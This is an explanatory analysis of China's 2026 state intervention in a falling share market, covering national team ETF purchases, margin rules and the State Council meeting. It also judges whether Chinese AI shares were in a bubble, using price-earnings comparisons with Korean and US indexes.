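The Chinese government had been trying to slow the rise in share prices before the crash, but from July it tried to slow their fall. Its measures became larger and more public over five months. On 27 November the State Council called for more state buying, and mainland shares had their biggest one-day gain in two years.

### The "slow bull" policy

Mainland share prices have a long history of booms and busts. The government wanted to replace that pattern with a "slow bull", a market that rises steadily, so that savers would keep their money in shares and provide funds for technology companies. According to the Reuters analysis, which AsiaOne also carried, the authorities cracked down on borrowing and on high-frequency trading, in which computers trade within fractions of a second. State-backed investors also sold shares during rallies, which holds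 prices back and leaves the state with cash to spend after a fall.

The clearest curb on borrowing came in January 2026. The exchanges raised the minimum margin ratio (the investor's own money as a percentage of the loan) from 80 to 100 per cent, according to 第一财经's *沪深北交易所降低融资保证金比例下限至80%* (2026).

The January rule did not prevent the boom. Margin loans peaked at about 3 trillion yuan in June, and the STAR 50 rose by three quarters in three months. Dong Baozhen, a fund manager in Beijing, told Reuters that the market had become a "speculative crazy bull". But the rule probably made July's downturn less severe. The STAR 50 fell 26 per cent that month, which would have brought investors who had borrowed the maximum under the old ratio very close to a margin call.

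Officials also gave investors mixed signals. They wanted a calm market, but they promoted AI as a national priority, and state-backed funds invested in companies such as Unitree. Some small investors took this support as a reason to buy.

### How the national team buys shares

"National team" is the common Chinese name for state-backed institutions that buy shares when the market falls sharply. The main ones are Central Huijin Investment and China Securities Finance Corporation, according to Yicai Global's *China Stocks Surge as State Council Vows Stronger Measures* (2026). In July, Global Times also applied the name to China Reform Holdings and China Chengtong, two state companies that manage investments for the central government.

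The team usually buys through ETFs. A large investor gives the fund manager cash, or a basket of the shares in the index, and receives new units of the fund. If the investor buys existing units on the stock market instead, their price tends to rise above the value of the underlying shares. Dealers can then profit by buying those shares, swapping them for new units and selling the units. Either way, the fund grows and someone has to buy the underlying shares.

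Observers can therefore estimate purchases from the change in the number of units. If a fund had 10 billion units yesterday and has 10.5 billion today, each worth 4 yuan, investors have put in a net 2 billion yuan. By this measure, ETFs of all kinds took in 229.1 billion yuan in one week in mid-July (沈, 2026, *中国诚通中国国新增持股票资产 近一周资金净流入宽基ETF超1500亿元*). Funds that track broad indexes received 156.1 billion of it, including 40.0 billion for CSI 300 funds and 19.6 billion for STAR 50 funds.

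The unit count does not show who bought the units. Analysts infer that the state is buying when very large sums enter broad-index funds on days when prices fall, but savers and insurers buy the same funds. The estimate also excludes shares that state companies buy directly.

### The July measures

On Sunday 19 July, after the STAR 50 had fallen 17 per cent in a week, China Reform and China Chengtong announced share purchases totalling about 60 billion yuan ($8.9 billion). In *Beijing steps in to stem China's stock market decline*, Zhang (2026) called this a clear sign of government intervention. State-backed shareholders of several other companies, including the train maker CRRC and the aluminium producer Chalco, announced that they would buy more shares or that the companies would buy back their own.

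Some of the 60 billion yuan may have been spent before the crash. China Chengtong said that it had bought nearly 10 billion yuan of shares "recently". China Reform said that a subsidiary had used more than 50 billion yuan from a special central-bank lending programme, alongside matching funds, according to Xinhua's *Chinese state-owned capital operation firms announce share purchase plans* (2026). The programme, which began in October 2024, provides cheap central-bank funding for loans that companies and their large shareholders use to buy shares. China Reform did not say when it had started drawing on it.

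Both companies emphasised firms owned by the central government rather than the shares that were falling fastest, though China Chengtong also promised to buy technology shares and ETFs.

On Monday 20 July Wu Qing, chairman of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), met investors in Beijing and promised to guard against market risks and strengthen supervision. Chi and Ma (2026) reported in *China’s ‘national team’ injects 60 billion yuan to support A-shares* that the Shanghai Composite rose 0.85 per cent that day and the STAR 50 only 0.19 per cent, to 1,718.69. The two companies' announced purchases equalled about 2 per cent of that day's turnover of 2.7 trillion yuan, though the companies may not have made them that day.

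Eleven days later the STAR 50 was 5 per cent lower, while shares in large state banks had reached record prices. This is roughly what one would expect if state money went mostly into state companies, though private investors were also buying bank shares at the time.

### October and early November

State buying appears to have increased again in mid-October. In the week before the CSI 300 entered its bear market, ETF inflows were the highest since July, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *What's going on in China?*. Wu met market participants in October to hear suggestions for improving the capital markets, according to the CSRC's website.

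The official figures for the following weeks are much larger than July's. Between early October and 27 November, investors put a net 800 billion yuan or slightly less (about $120 billion) into equity ETFs, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). They had added roughly 500 billion to stock funds in the third quarter, so the weekly pace had more than doubled. Share buybacks and purchases by large shareholders added almost 60 billion yuan.

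Xinhua also listed mutual funds, brokers, hedge funds, insurers and the social security fund as net buyers over the same period. If all these institutions were net buyers, others must have sold heavily, most likely individuals who owned shares directly, foreign investors and founders.

The buying did not stop the decline. The CSI 300 lost 8.5 per cent in October, which EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports China Regulator Told Banks to Pause IPOs* (2026) called its weakest month in more than ten years, although it had lost more in July. The market might have fallen faster without state purchases, but the 800 billion yuan spent over seven or eight weeks was only about 1 per cent of turnover, which ran at 2 trillion yuan a day.

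On Monday 2 November, the central bank improved the terms of its loans for share buybacks, including the interest rate, and held the third operation of a swap programme for brokers, funds and insurers. These institutions exchange assets that are hard to sell quickly for government bonds or similar securities, which they can use to raise cash for buying shares. The CSRC promised the same day to review the rules on margin loans, according to a headline carried with 每日经济新闻's *沪深北交易所降低融资保证金比例下限至80% 理论上可带来增量资金近4000亿元* (2026).

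The CSRC may also have tried to reduce the supply of shares. On 3 November the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that the CSRC had told investment banks to pause new listings and large sales by existing shareholders until the market recovered. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. RYT9's *ก.ล.ต.จีนสั่งเบรก IPO-สกัดผู้ถือหุ้นใหญ่เทขาย* described these instructions as "window guidance", informal advice that a regulator gives without publishing a rule.

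If the report is accurate, a shortage of buyers was not the only reason technology companies' listing plans stalled in the autumn. The pause would support existing shares but work against a central aim of the slow bull policy, to let such companies raise money from savers.

### Easier borrowing from the end of November

American shares plunged on Friday 20 November. Two days later, China's stock exchanges said they would lower the margin ratio to 80 per cent on 30 November, reversing the increase they had made ten and a half months earlier. They noted that investors were borrowing much less and that overall debt was not high. The change could in theory bring nearly 400 billion yuan into the market, according to Xinhua's *China announces measures to steady stock market* (2026).

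That estimate is a maximum, because investors may not want to borrow that much. Margin loans grew by 15.5 billion yuan on 1 December, about 4 per cent of the maximum. The rule also helps existing borrowers, because brokers can apply the lower ratio when they calculate how much more these customers may borrow.

The exchanges also extended some fee waivers to 2028, and the Shenzhen exchange proposed market makers for ChiNext shares. A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell a share, which makes it easier for investors to trade when others have withdrawn. This could soften sudden drops in ChiNext prices but would not give investors a reason to hold the shares for long.

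### The State Council meeting of 27 November

Premier Li Qiang chaired the State Council's executive meeting on Friday 27 November. Xinhua's official summary, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), describes the capital market as "vital to overall economic development". Ministers wanted state-backed funds to do more to steady the market and Central Huijin to provide "sufficient liquidity" as a quasi-stabilisation fund. A stabilisation fund uses public money to buy shares when prices fall sharply. Ministers also wanted listed companies to pay larger dividends and buy back more shares, and insurers and pension funds to invest more.

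The English summary refers to "state-backed funds", but the full Chinese text, which Securities Times republished, uses the popular term "national team". It also promises to punish false accounts and illegal share sales by large holders. Liu (2026) reported in *China's State Council meeting calls for greater role by 'national team'* that the term had never appeared before in a summary of a State Council executive meeting. This was also the second such meeting in a month at which the council gave specific directions on the capital market.

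Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Yicai Global that state buying had changed from a temporary crisis response into a permanent part of economic policy. He may prove right, but the summary doesn't specify a budget for Central Huijin, a price at which it should buy or a rule for when it should sell.

The government published the summary just before afternoon trading began, instead of waiting until after the close as usual. More than 5,000 shares rose that day. The CSI 300 gained 4.17 per cent to close at 4,063.06. It and the Shanghai Composite had their best day since October 2024. ChiNext rose 11.61 per cent and the STAR Composite, a broader index than the STAR 50, rose 14.21 per cent. Growth shares had already been rising that morning, so the announcement cannot account for all of their gain.

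The gains shrank on Monday 30 November and turned into a loss the next day. The table gives the Shanghai Composite's closes, from Liu, ABC Bourse's *Chine* (2026), 第一财经's *A股收盘｜沪指跌0.1% 化工股爆发* (2026) and 漆's *收盘｜上证指数跌1.24% 元件板块走低* (2026). Monday's close is calculated from Tuesday's close and percentage change.

| Date | Shanghai Composite | Change | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | 3,606 | Up 3.7 per cent | State Council summary published at midday |
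| 30 November | About 3,675 | Up about 1.9 per cent | Central bank adds money to the banking system; new margin ratio takes effect |
| 1 December | 3,653 | Down 0.6 per cent | Worries about trade with the United States |
| 2 December | 3,668 | Up 0.4 per cent | Partial recovery |
| 3 December | 3,664 | Down 0.1 per cent | Little change in the main indexes |
| 4 December | 3,619 | Down 1.2 per cent | Nearly 5,100 shares fall |

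The Composite ended the week slightly above its close on the day of the announcement and about 4 per cent above its close the day before. The growth-focused ChiNext was weaker. It lost 4.48 per cent on 4 December and finished 46 per cent below its end-June level, compared with 49 per cent two weeks earlier.

RYT9 attributed the fall on 4 December partly to fading support from the government's measures. Bad news from abroad was probably at least as important. South Korean shares fell more than 5 per cent that day and Japan's Nikkei 2.7 per cent, after the report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target.

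### The change to ETF data

On the day of the State Council meeting, the Shenzhen exchange told data companies that it would stop supplying four sets of real-time figures on the creation and redemption of ETF units from 30 November. This partly supports the claim that Beijing stopped publishing the data investors use to track state purchases. Bloomberg reported the change, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *彭博：深交所停发ETF实时申赎数据 投资者难追踪国家队动向* (2026). Reuters confirmed it with people at the data company Tonghuashun and at two brokers, according to Now TV's *中國據報暫停發布部分ETF實時交易數據* (2026).

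The Shenzhen exchange now publishes the figures on the next trading day. The daily estimates described above are still possible, but traders can no longer watch the state's probable purchases of Shenzhen ETFs in real time. Bloomberg reported that the Shanghai exchange had never published such data, while Reuters could not establish whether it had. Shenzhen gave no reason for the change.

One possible reason is that the data made state buying more expensive. Computer-driven funds had used the data to detect the national team's purchases and trade on them, and could in principle buy ahead of the state and sell to it at a higher price. Reuters' sources said those strategies no longer worked. But some precedents look more like attempts to limit bad news. Shanghai suspended its volatility index after a market slump in 2018, and in 2024 the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges stopped publishing some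 real-time figures on foreign trading.

### Should the state have intervened?

Supporters of intervention worry mainly about damage outside the share market. By late November, falling share prices had begun to affect bonds and savings products. Households also spend less when they feel poorer, and many had already lost confidence during China's property crisis. The hedge fund iFund Asset Management told clients that market sentiment had been close to collapse, trend reported.

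There is little evidence that this damage was already large. Nomura lowered its forecast for fourth-quarter growth by 0.2 percentage points, and only partly because of the market. Many of the strongest warnings came from fund managers, who benefit when the state buys what they own. Still, a reasonable argument for acting early is that a wave of withdrawals could be hard to stop by the time losses in savings products appeared in economic data.

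One objection to the purchases is that the state was supporting prices that were still too high. In late October the STAR 50 traded at around 100 times its companies' past profits, compared with 30 times for the American Nasdaq 100. Whoever put 19.6 billion yuan into STAR 50 funds in mid-July had lost at least 23 per cent of that money by late October, even if they bought at that week's closing level. The objection is weaker for ChiNext, whose ratio of price to past profits had fallen to a record low by late November, according to Xinhua.

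Intervention can also encourage the next boom. Analysts at Citi called the State Council's statement a "policy put", meaning investors may now expect the government to step in whenever prices fall far enough. Investors who expect this have less reason to avoid expensive shares or limit their borrowing, just as the exchanges have allowed them to borrow more. Dong, who blames the earlier technology rally for the turmoil, said the rescue would be a failure if it set off another boom.

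Delaying the ETF data makes it slightly harder for investors who see prices rise during the day to tell whether private buyers have returned or the state is buying.

Morgan Stanley expected state purchases to steady the market at least until January. It thought a more lasting rise was possible from the second quarter of 2027, once profit forecasts had stopped falling. Barclays thought a lasting recovery would probably require a stronger economy, higher expected profits and more confidence among private companies. The national team sold into rallies before the crash. If it does so again, much of what it bought in the autumn will return to the market as prices rise, which could slow a recovery.

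## Whether a bubble burst, and what the fall means for AI shares elsewhere

A bubble exists when share prices are so high that no plausible future profits could justify them, so comparing prices with profits is a better test than the size of a fall. A fall of 40 per cent does not prove that Chinese AI shares were in a bubble, because shares also fall when a company's prospects get worse, as Innolight's would under an American ban, or when borrowers have to sell whatever they own. South Korea's main index, the Kospi, fell almost as far between June and October. Yet even at its June peak, it was priced at only about 17 times the yearly profits its companies were earning by the autumn, based on data from Siblis Research's *KOSPI (South Korea) P/E ratio & earnings growth* (2026).

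### What the price-earnings ratios show

If a share costs 100 yuan and the company earned 4 yuan per share over the past year, its trailing price-earnings ratio is 25. If analysts expect the company to earn 8 yuan per share next year, its forward ratio is 12.5. For an index, the ratio is usually the total market value of its companies divided by their total profits.

A high trailing ratio can mean that investors are too hopeful or that profits are temporarily low. Siblis Research points out that the Kospi's ratio rose above 27 in 2020 because profits had collapsed. The STAR 50's profits were also low when its rally began. According to Finet (2026), analysts kept cutting their forecasts for the index from 2023 to 2025, while electronics and solar companies suffered from having built too many factories. By April 2026, analysts expected the index's profits to grow by more than 170 per cent that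 year.

According to a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, the STAR 50 traded at nearly 250 times trailing earnings at its high and about 100 times in late October, compared with 30 times for the Nasdaq 100. A 40 per cent price fall alone would have lowered the ratio only to 150, so either profits rose by about half or the two STAR 50 figures cover different companies or use different methods.

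The ratio depends on how it is calculated. The Shanghai Stock Exchange put it at only 128.5 on 10 July, which implies about 137 at the June closing high. The exchange leaves out loss-makers and uses the previous year's profits, so its ratio moves almost entirely with the share price between annual reports. By that method, the ratio would have fallen 40 per cent from the June high, to about 83 in late October. The Reuters ratio fell 60 per cent, so it must reflect newer profits, and it probably counts losses too.

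Counting companies' losses can greatly change an index's price-to-earnings ratio. Suppose an index has two companies, one worth 100 billion yuan with a profit of 2 billion and one worth 50 billion with a loss of 1 billion. Together they are worth 150 times their combined profit. If the second company breaks even the next year, the ratio drops to 75, even if share prices and the first company's profit stay the same.

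The forecast that Finet reports makes a 50 per cent rise in four-quarter profits quite believable. Suppose the index's companies earned 100 yuan in 2025 and 270 yuan in 2026, spread evenly over each year. Their profits over the latest four quarters would be 142.5 yuan after the first-quarter reports, 185 after the half-year reports and 227.5 after the third-quarter reports. Compared with the first-quarter figure, that is an increase of 30 per cent by the half-year and 60 per cent by the third quarter. Only some companies had published third-quarter accounts by late October, so the increase at that point would probably be between the two.

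Replacing five of the index's fifty companies in September probably explains less of the difference. To explain all of it, the replacements would have had to raise the index's total profit by half, which could happen only if the new companies were exceptionally profitable or the departing ones had very large losses.

The forward price-to-earnings ratios fit this explanation. Free Press Journal gives a ratio of more than 80 for 30 June and more than 40 for mid-October. If profit forecasts had stayed the same, a 40 per cent fall in prices would have lowered a ratio of 80 to 48, so analysts had probably not changed their forecasts much. Investors had become less willing to pay for the profits that analysts expected.

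Whether the June price was a bubble depends on how fast profits would have had to grow to justify it. In the table, an investor wants a return of 8 per cent a year for ten years and receives no dividends, so the price has to rise to 2.16 times its starting level. The investor expects the shares to trade at 30 times trailing profits at the end. The October column is based on a starting price of 48 times forward profits.

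| | June high | Late October |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing price-earnings ratio | 250 | 100 |
| Profits needed in ten years, as a multiple of trailing profits | 18 | 7.2 |
| Part of that increase that analysts expected in the first year | About 3 times | About 2 times |
| Growth needed in each of the next nine years | At least 21 per cent | About 15 per cent |

The profits of the Nasdaq 100's companies grew by 18.8 per cent a year over the past five years, according to Siblis Research (2026). To justify the June price, the STAR 50's companies had to triple their profits in a year and then increase them faster than that for almost ten years. A few companies might do it, but fifty of them in industries with frequent gluts almost certainly would not, so "bubble" is a fair description of the index in June.

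The October price is harder to judge. It requires profits to grow by 15 per cent a year, which is demanding but possible. If investors in ten years paid only 20 times profits, the required growth would rise to about 20 per cent a year.

### The disagreement over the bubble

Some investors had warned of a bubble before prices fell, which is better evidence of one than warnings made afterwards. TechCentral.ie's *Chinese hedge funds warn of 'super bubble' in the AI sector* (2026) appeared on 29 June, the day before the STAR 50's highest close. The hedge fund Wealspring, whose head Yang Dong is known for predicting the 2007 market peak, told its investors that many AI infrastructure companies were mediocre, had no lasting advantage over competitors and constantly needed new capital. It thought some well-known Chinese AI shares could fall by more than 80 per cent.

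Z.AI's shares have since fallen about 90 per cent, but Wealspring's reasoning was only partly right. Moore Threads and MetaX did spend more cash than their operations brought in, but Innolight and CXMT made large profits. Wealspring's view was also not the common one. In May, the broker CSC Financial found that four other Chinese hedge funds doubted AI investments, four were optimistic and seven were neutral.

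Dong Baozhen and Wang Zhuo, two of the fund managers Reuters interviewed in October, said that a bubble had burst. Wang's main reason was the price war he expected among chip makers and AI suppliers. *Has China's AI bubble already burst?* (D'Silva, 2026) made the same argument and compared AI with solar panels and electric cars, where subsidies had encouraged too many companies to make similar products.

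The STAR 50 has been through a boom and bust before, since several of its members are solar companies. Finet recounts that solar equipment was scarce and very profitable in 2022, so companies built more factories. When the factories opened, demand was growing more slowly, and the companies cut prices until their profits collapsed. AI chips could follow the same path, although any price war had hardly begun by September.

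D'Silva also compared the AI boom with the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s. A new technique had allowed one cable to carry 16 streams of data instead of one, and companies expected internet traffic to keep multiplying. The internet did change the economy, but many companies that laid the cables lost money, so a bubble can form around a technology that works. Unitree may be an example, since its net profit fell 17 per cent in its first results after listing as its research costs doubled.

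In late November, Jian Shi Cortesi of GAM Investments thought Chinese AI shares would have to fall another 30 to 50 per cent to become attractive, Faisal reported. If the STAR 50's forward price-earnings ratio was then about 45, such a fall would take it to between 23 and 32, compared with 21 for the Nasdaq 100 in October. Cortesi in effect wanted Chinese shares to cost not much more than American ones relative to earnings, which seems reasonable given the greater political risk in China. But an investor can find a share unattractive without its price being a bubble.

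Other investors saw the fall as a chance to buy. In October Goldman Sachs put Innolight and CXMT on a revised list of dozens of recommended Chinese AI shares. William Bratton, a strategist at BNP Paribas Securities, said the market offered opportunities for careful buyers. These recommendations concern particular companies, so they contradict the pessimists less than they seem to. CXMT, for instance, was far cheaper relative to its profits than the STAR 50, though that gives little protection if memory prices fall.

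Goldman's record on whether Chinese AI shares were in a bubble is mixed. In November 2025 its chief China equity strategist, Liu Jingjin, said the rally was far from a bubble because Chinese companies were concentrating on AI applications that could soon earn money, according to iTiger's *Goldman Sachs Bullish on China AI Stocks* (2025). That may have been right at the time, but the following spring investors put their money mostly into makers of chips and optical modules, and his argument hardly applied to them.

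*Peking greift durch* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected a quick recovery and that the national team still had plenty of money. State buying can raise share prices without making them easier to justify, however, and the bank's hopes for a more lasting rise depended on profit forecasts.

Analysts told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that the fall did not necessarily mean trouble for China's AI ambitions (*Has China's AI bubble burst?*, 2026). Events in July support this view. In the week when the STAR 50 lost 17 per cent, a Chinese AI start-up announced a breakthrough that surprised investors around the world. A long slump could still slow companies such as Z.AI that need to sell shares to pay for research.

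Few of the optimists now defend June's prices. They mostly argue that some companies have become cheap enough to buy, so the disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. The word "bubble" also does not describe the whole sector. Tencent and Alibaba were falling throughout the spring rally, and their shares had never traded at anything like 250 times profits.

### How AI shares did in other countries

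Schwartz asked in The Week whether the Chinese fall would affect AI markets elsewhere. By late October, American shares had hardly moved since late June. Nasdaq 100 futures, contracts that closely follow the index, stood at 29,302.50 on 26 June, according to GuruFocus' *Nasdaq 100 Futures (^NQ) E10* (2026). The index itself was at 29,713 on 28 October, just over 1 per cent higher, according to prices shown with Tiarsmith's article.

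South Korea's experience was much closer to China's. *Korea's AI-heavy market now sets the tone for global stocks* (Hsu, Yokoyama and Kondo, 2026) reports that by mid-July the Kospi had fallen 25 per cent from its June peak, a loss of $1 trillion, but was still up 62 per cent for the year. These figures imply that the peak was about 116 per cent above the level at the start of the year. Siblis Research's ratios and profit figures imply that the index was up only about 36 per cent for the year at the end of October, or about 37 per cent below its peak.

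| Index | Change from June to late October | Trailing ratio, October | Forward ratio, October | Profit growth that forecasts imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 50 | Down 40 per cent from high | About 100 | Above 40 | Up to 150 per cent |
| Kospi | Down about 37 per cent from peak (estimate) | 10.4 | 4.2 | 150 per cent |
| Nasdaq 100 | Up about 1 per cent from 26 June | 32.8 | 21.2 | 54 per cent |

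South Korea's Kospi fell nearly as far as the STAR 50, although Korean investors had no Chinese tax campaign or CXMT listing to worry about. Both markets depend heavily on AI hardware, both had risen very fast, and in both, small investors do much of the trading, often with borrowed money. Worries about hardware demand and the forced sales that followed probably explain more of the Chinese fall than a comparison with the Nasdaq alone suggests, since that comparison points mostly to Chinese causes.

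Korean shares may not be as cheap as the Kospi's very low ratios suggest. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make up about 60 per cent of the market's value, so the index depends largely on memory chips. Total profits had risen 122 per cent in a year, and analysts expected them to rise another 150 per cent. The forward ratio of 4.2 relies on that forecast and will prove far too low if memory prices fall.

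The American, Taiwanese and South Korean indexes that Faisal compared with China's were still up for the year in late November, partly because they had gained so much before the fall. The Kospi had more than doubled by June and could lose over a third without falling below its January level, whereas the STAR 50 had gained 64 per cent. China was also behind before the crash. The Business Times reported that the MSCI China Index lost 15 per cent in the first half of 2026, worse than every market except Indonesia's.

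### How the fall could spread

The fall could spread to AI shares elsewhere through investment funds. South Korean shares make up 23 per cent of the MSCI Emerging Markets Index and Chinese shares 19 per cent, according to RBC Wealth Management's *South Korea In Focus*. If Chinese losses led investors to withdraw $1 billion from funds that track the index, those funds would have to sell about $230 million of Korean shares and $190 million of Chinese ones. The effect is probably modest, because foreigners own little of the mainland market and the funds own few American shares.

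Falling prices can also frighten investors elsewhere, but in 2026 traders abroad were watching Seoul more than Shanghai. On Monday 13 July the Kospi fell almost 9 per cent because of doubts about AI demand. Hsu and colleagues reported that SK Hynix's American-listed shares then fell 9.3 per cent and pulled down other large chip shares.

The 60-day correlation between the Kospi and the Nasdaq 100 reached 0.46, according to Bloomberg, against a five-year average of 0.16. A correlation of 1 would mean the indexes always moved in step, and 0 that they moved independently. Even at 0.46, they shared only about a fifth of their daily variation (0.46 squared is 0.21). The correlation was stronger when Korean shares were falling. Chinese losses could reach Wall Street indirectly if they unsettled Korean investors, but in June it was a slump in Seoul that unsettled investors in Hong Kong and mainland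 China.

Selling also spread from the United States to Asia. Shares in Seoul, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Singapore all fell heavily on 23 November after a rout on Wall Street, according to CNA's *Asian tech back in the firing line* (2026). Four weeks earlier, Reuters had called the Chinese crash an "ill omen" for world markets. American AI shares then had a bad November, but that does not mean China caused it. D'Silva reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in the last week of October because its AI spending had raised concerns about its cash flow. The whole STAR 50 had lost about the same amount in four months.

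Chinese chip makers could also affect foreign companies' sales. If CXMT and its Chinese rivals cut memory prices to win customers, Samsung and SK Hynix might have to follow, because buyers can fairly easily switch between makers. A fall in Chinese share prices might even reduce this risk by making new Chinese factories harder to finance.

The success of Chinese AI may threaten American AI shares more than the fall in Chinese share prices does. When DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that it could train a strong model cheaply, Nvidia lost $600 billion in value in one day. The breakthrough of July 2026 had a similar but smaller effect, as chip shares around the world fell because investors again doubted that AI needs so much spending on data centres.

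Morningstar's *GQG* takes this argument further. Kersmanc, an analyst at the investment firm GQG, points out that developers increasingly use cheap Chinese open models, and that a phone can already run a small model for tasks such as live translation without contacting a data centre. China has 500 data centres planned and the United States has 5,500. If AI shifts towards such models, much of the American construction will be unnecessary. But people may use far more AI as it gets cheaper. Alibaba and Tencent had to buy more computing power in 2026 as use of their models grew.

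### Why American shares held up better

Profit growth accounts for much of the difference. The Nasdaq 100's trailing price-earnings ratio was 32.8 in October, compared with 32.3 at the end of 2025 and 32.4 a year before that. Its companies' profits had grown by almost 50 per cent in a year, so their shares could rise a long way without becoming more expensive relative to profits. The STAR 50 rose by 75 per cent between April and June, much faster than any growth in its companies' profits.

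D'Silva emphasises that state backing encouraged small Chinese investors to buy at prices that could be justified only if nothing went wrong. Chinese developers also have poorer access to advanced chips and face strong price competition from open-weight models.

American shares are still at risk. The trailing ratio looks moderate only because current profits are very high. The Nasdaq 100 traded at 54 times its companies' average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, according to Siblis Research. D'Silva also cites an estimate that large cloud companies and chip makers have taken on $3.7 trillion in debt and lease commitments to build data centres. They must keep making those payments even if their AI revenue disappoints. Chinese AI companies have relied more on selling shares, so a fall in share prices hurts their shareholders but does not force the companies to repay anything.

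Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) discussed a scenario in which an American bubble burst and China gained in the long term. Instead, Chinese shares fell first. If American shares now follow, China may gain less than in that scenario, because its technology companies would be trying to raise money from investors who had already lost enthusiasm for them.
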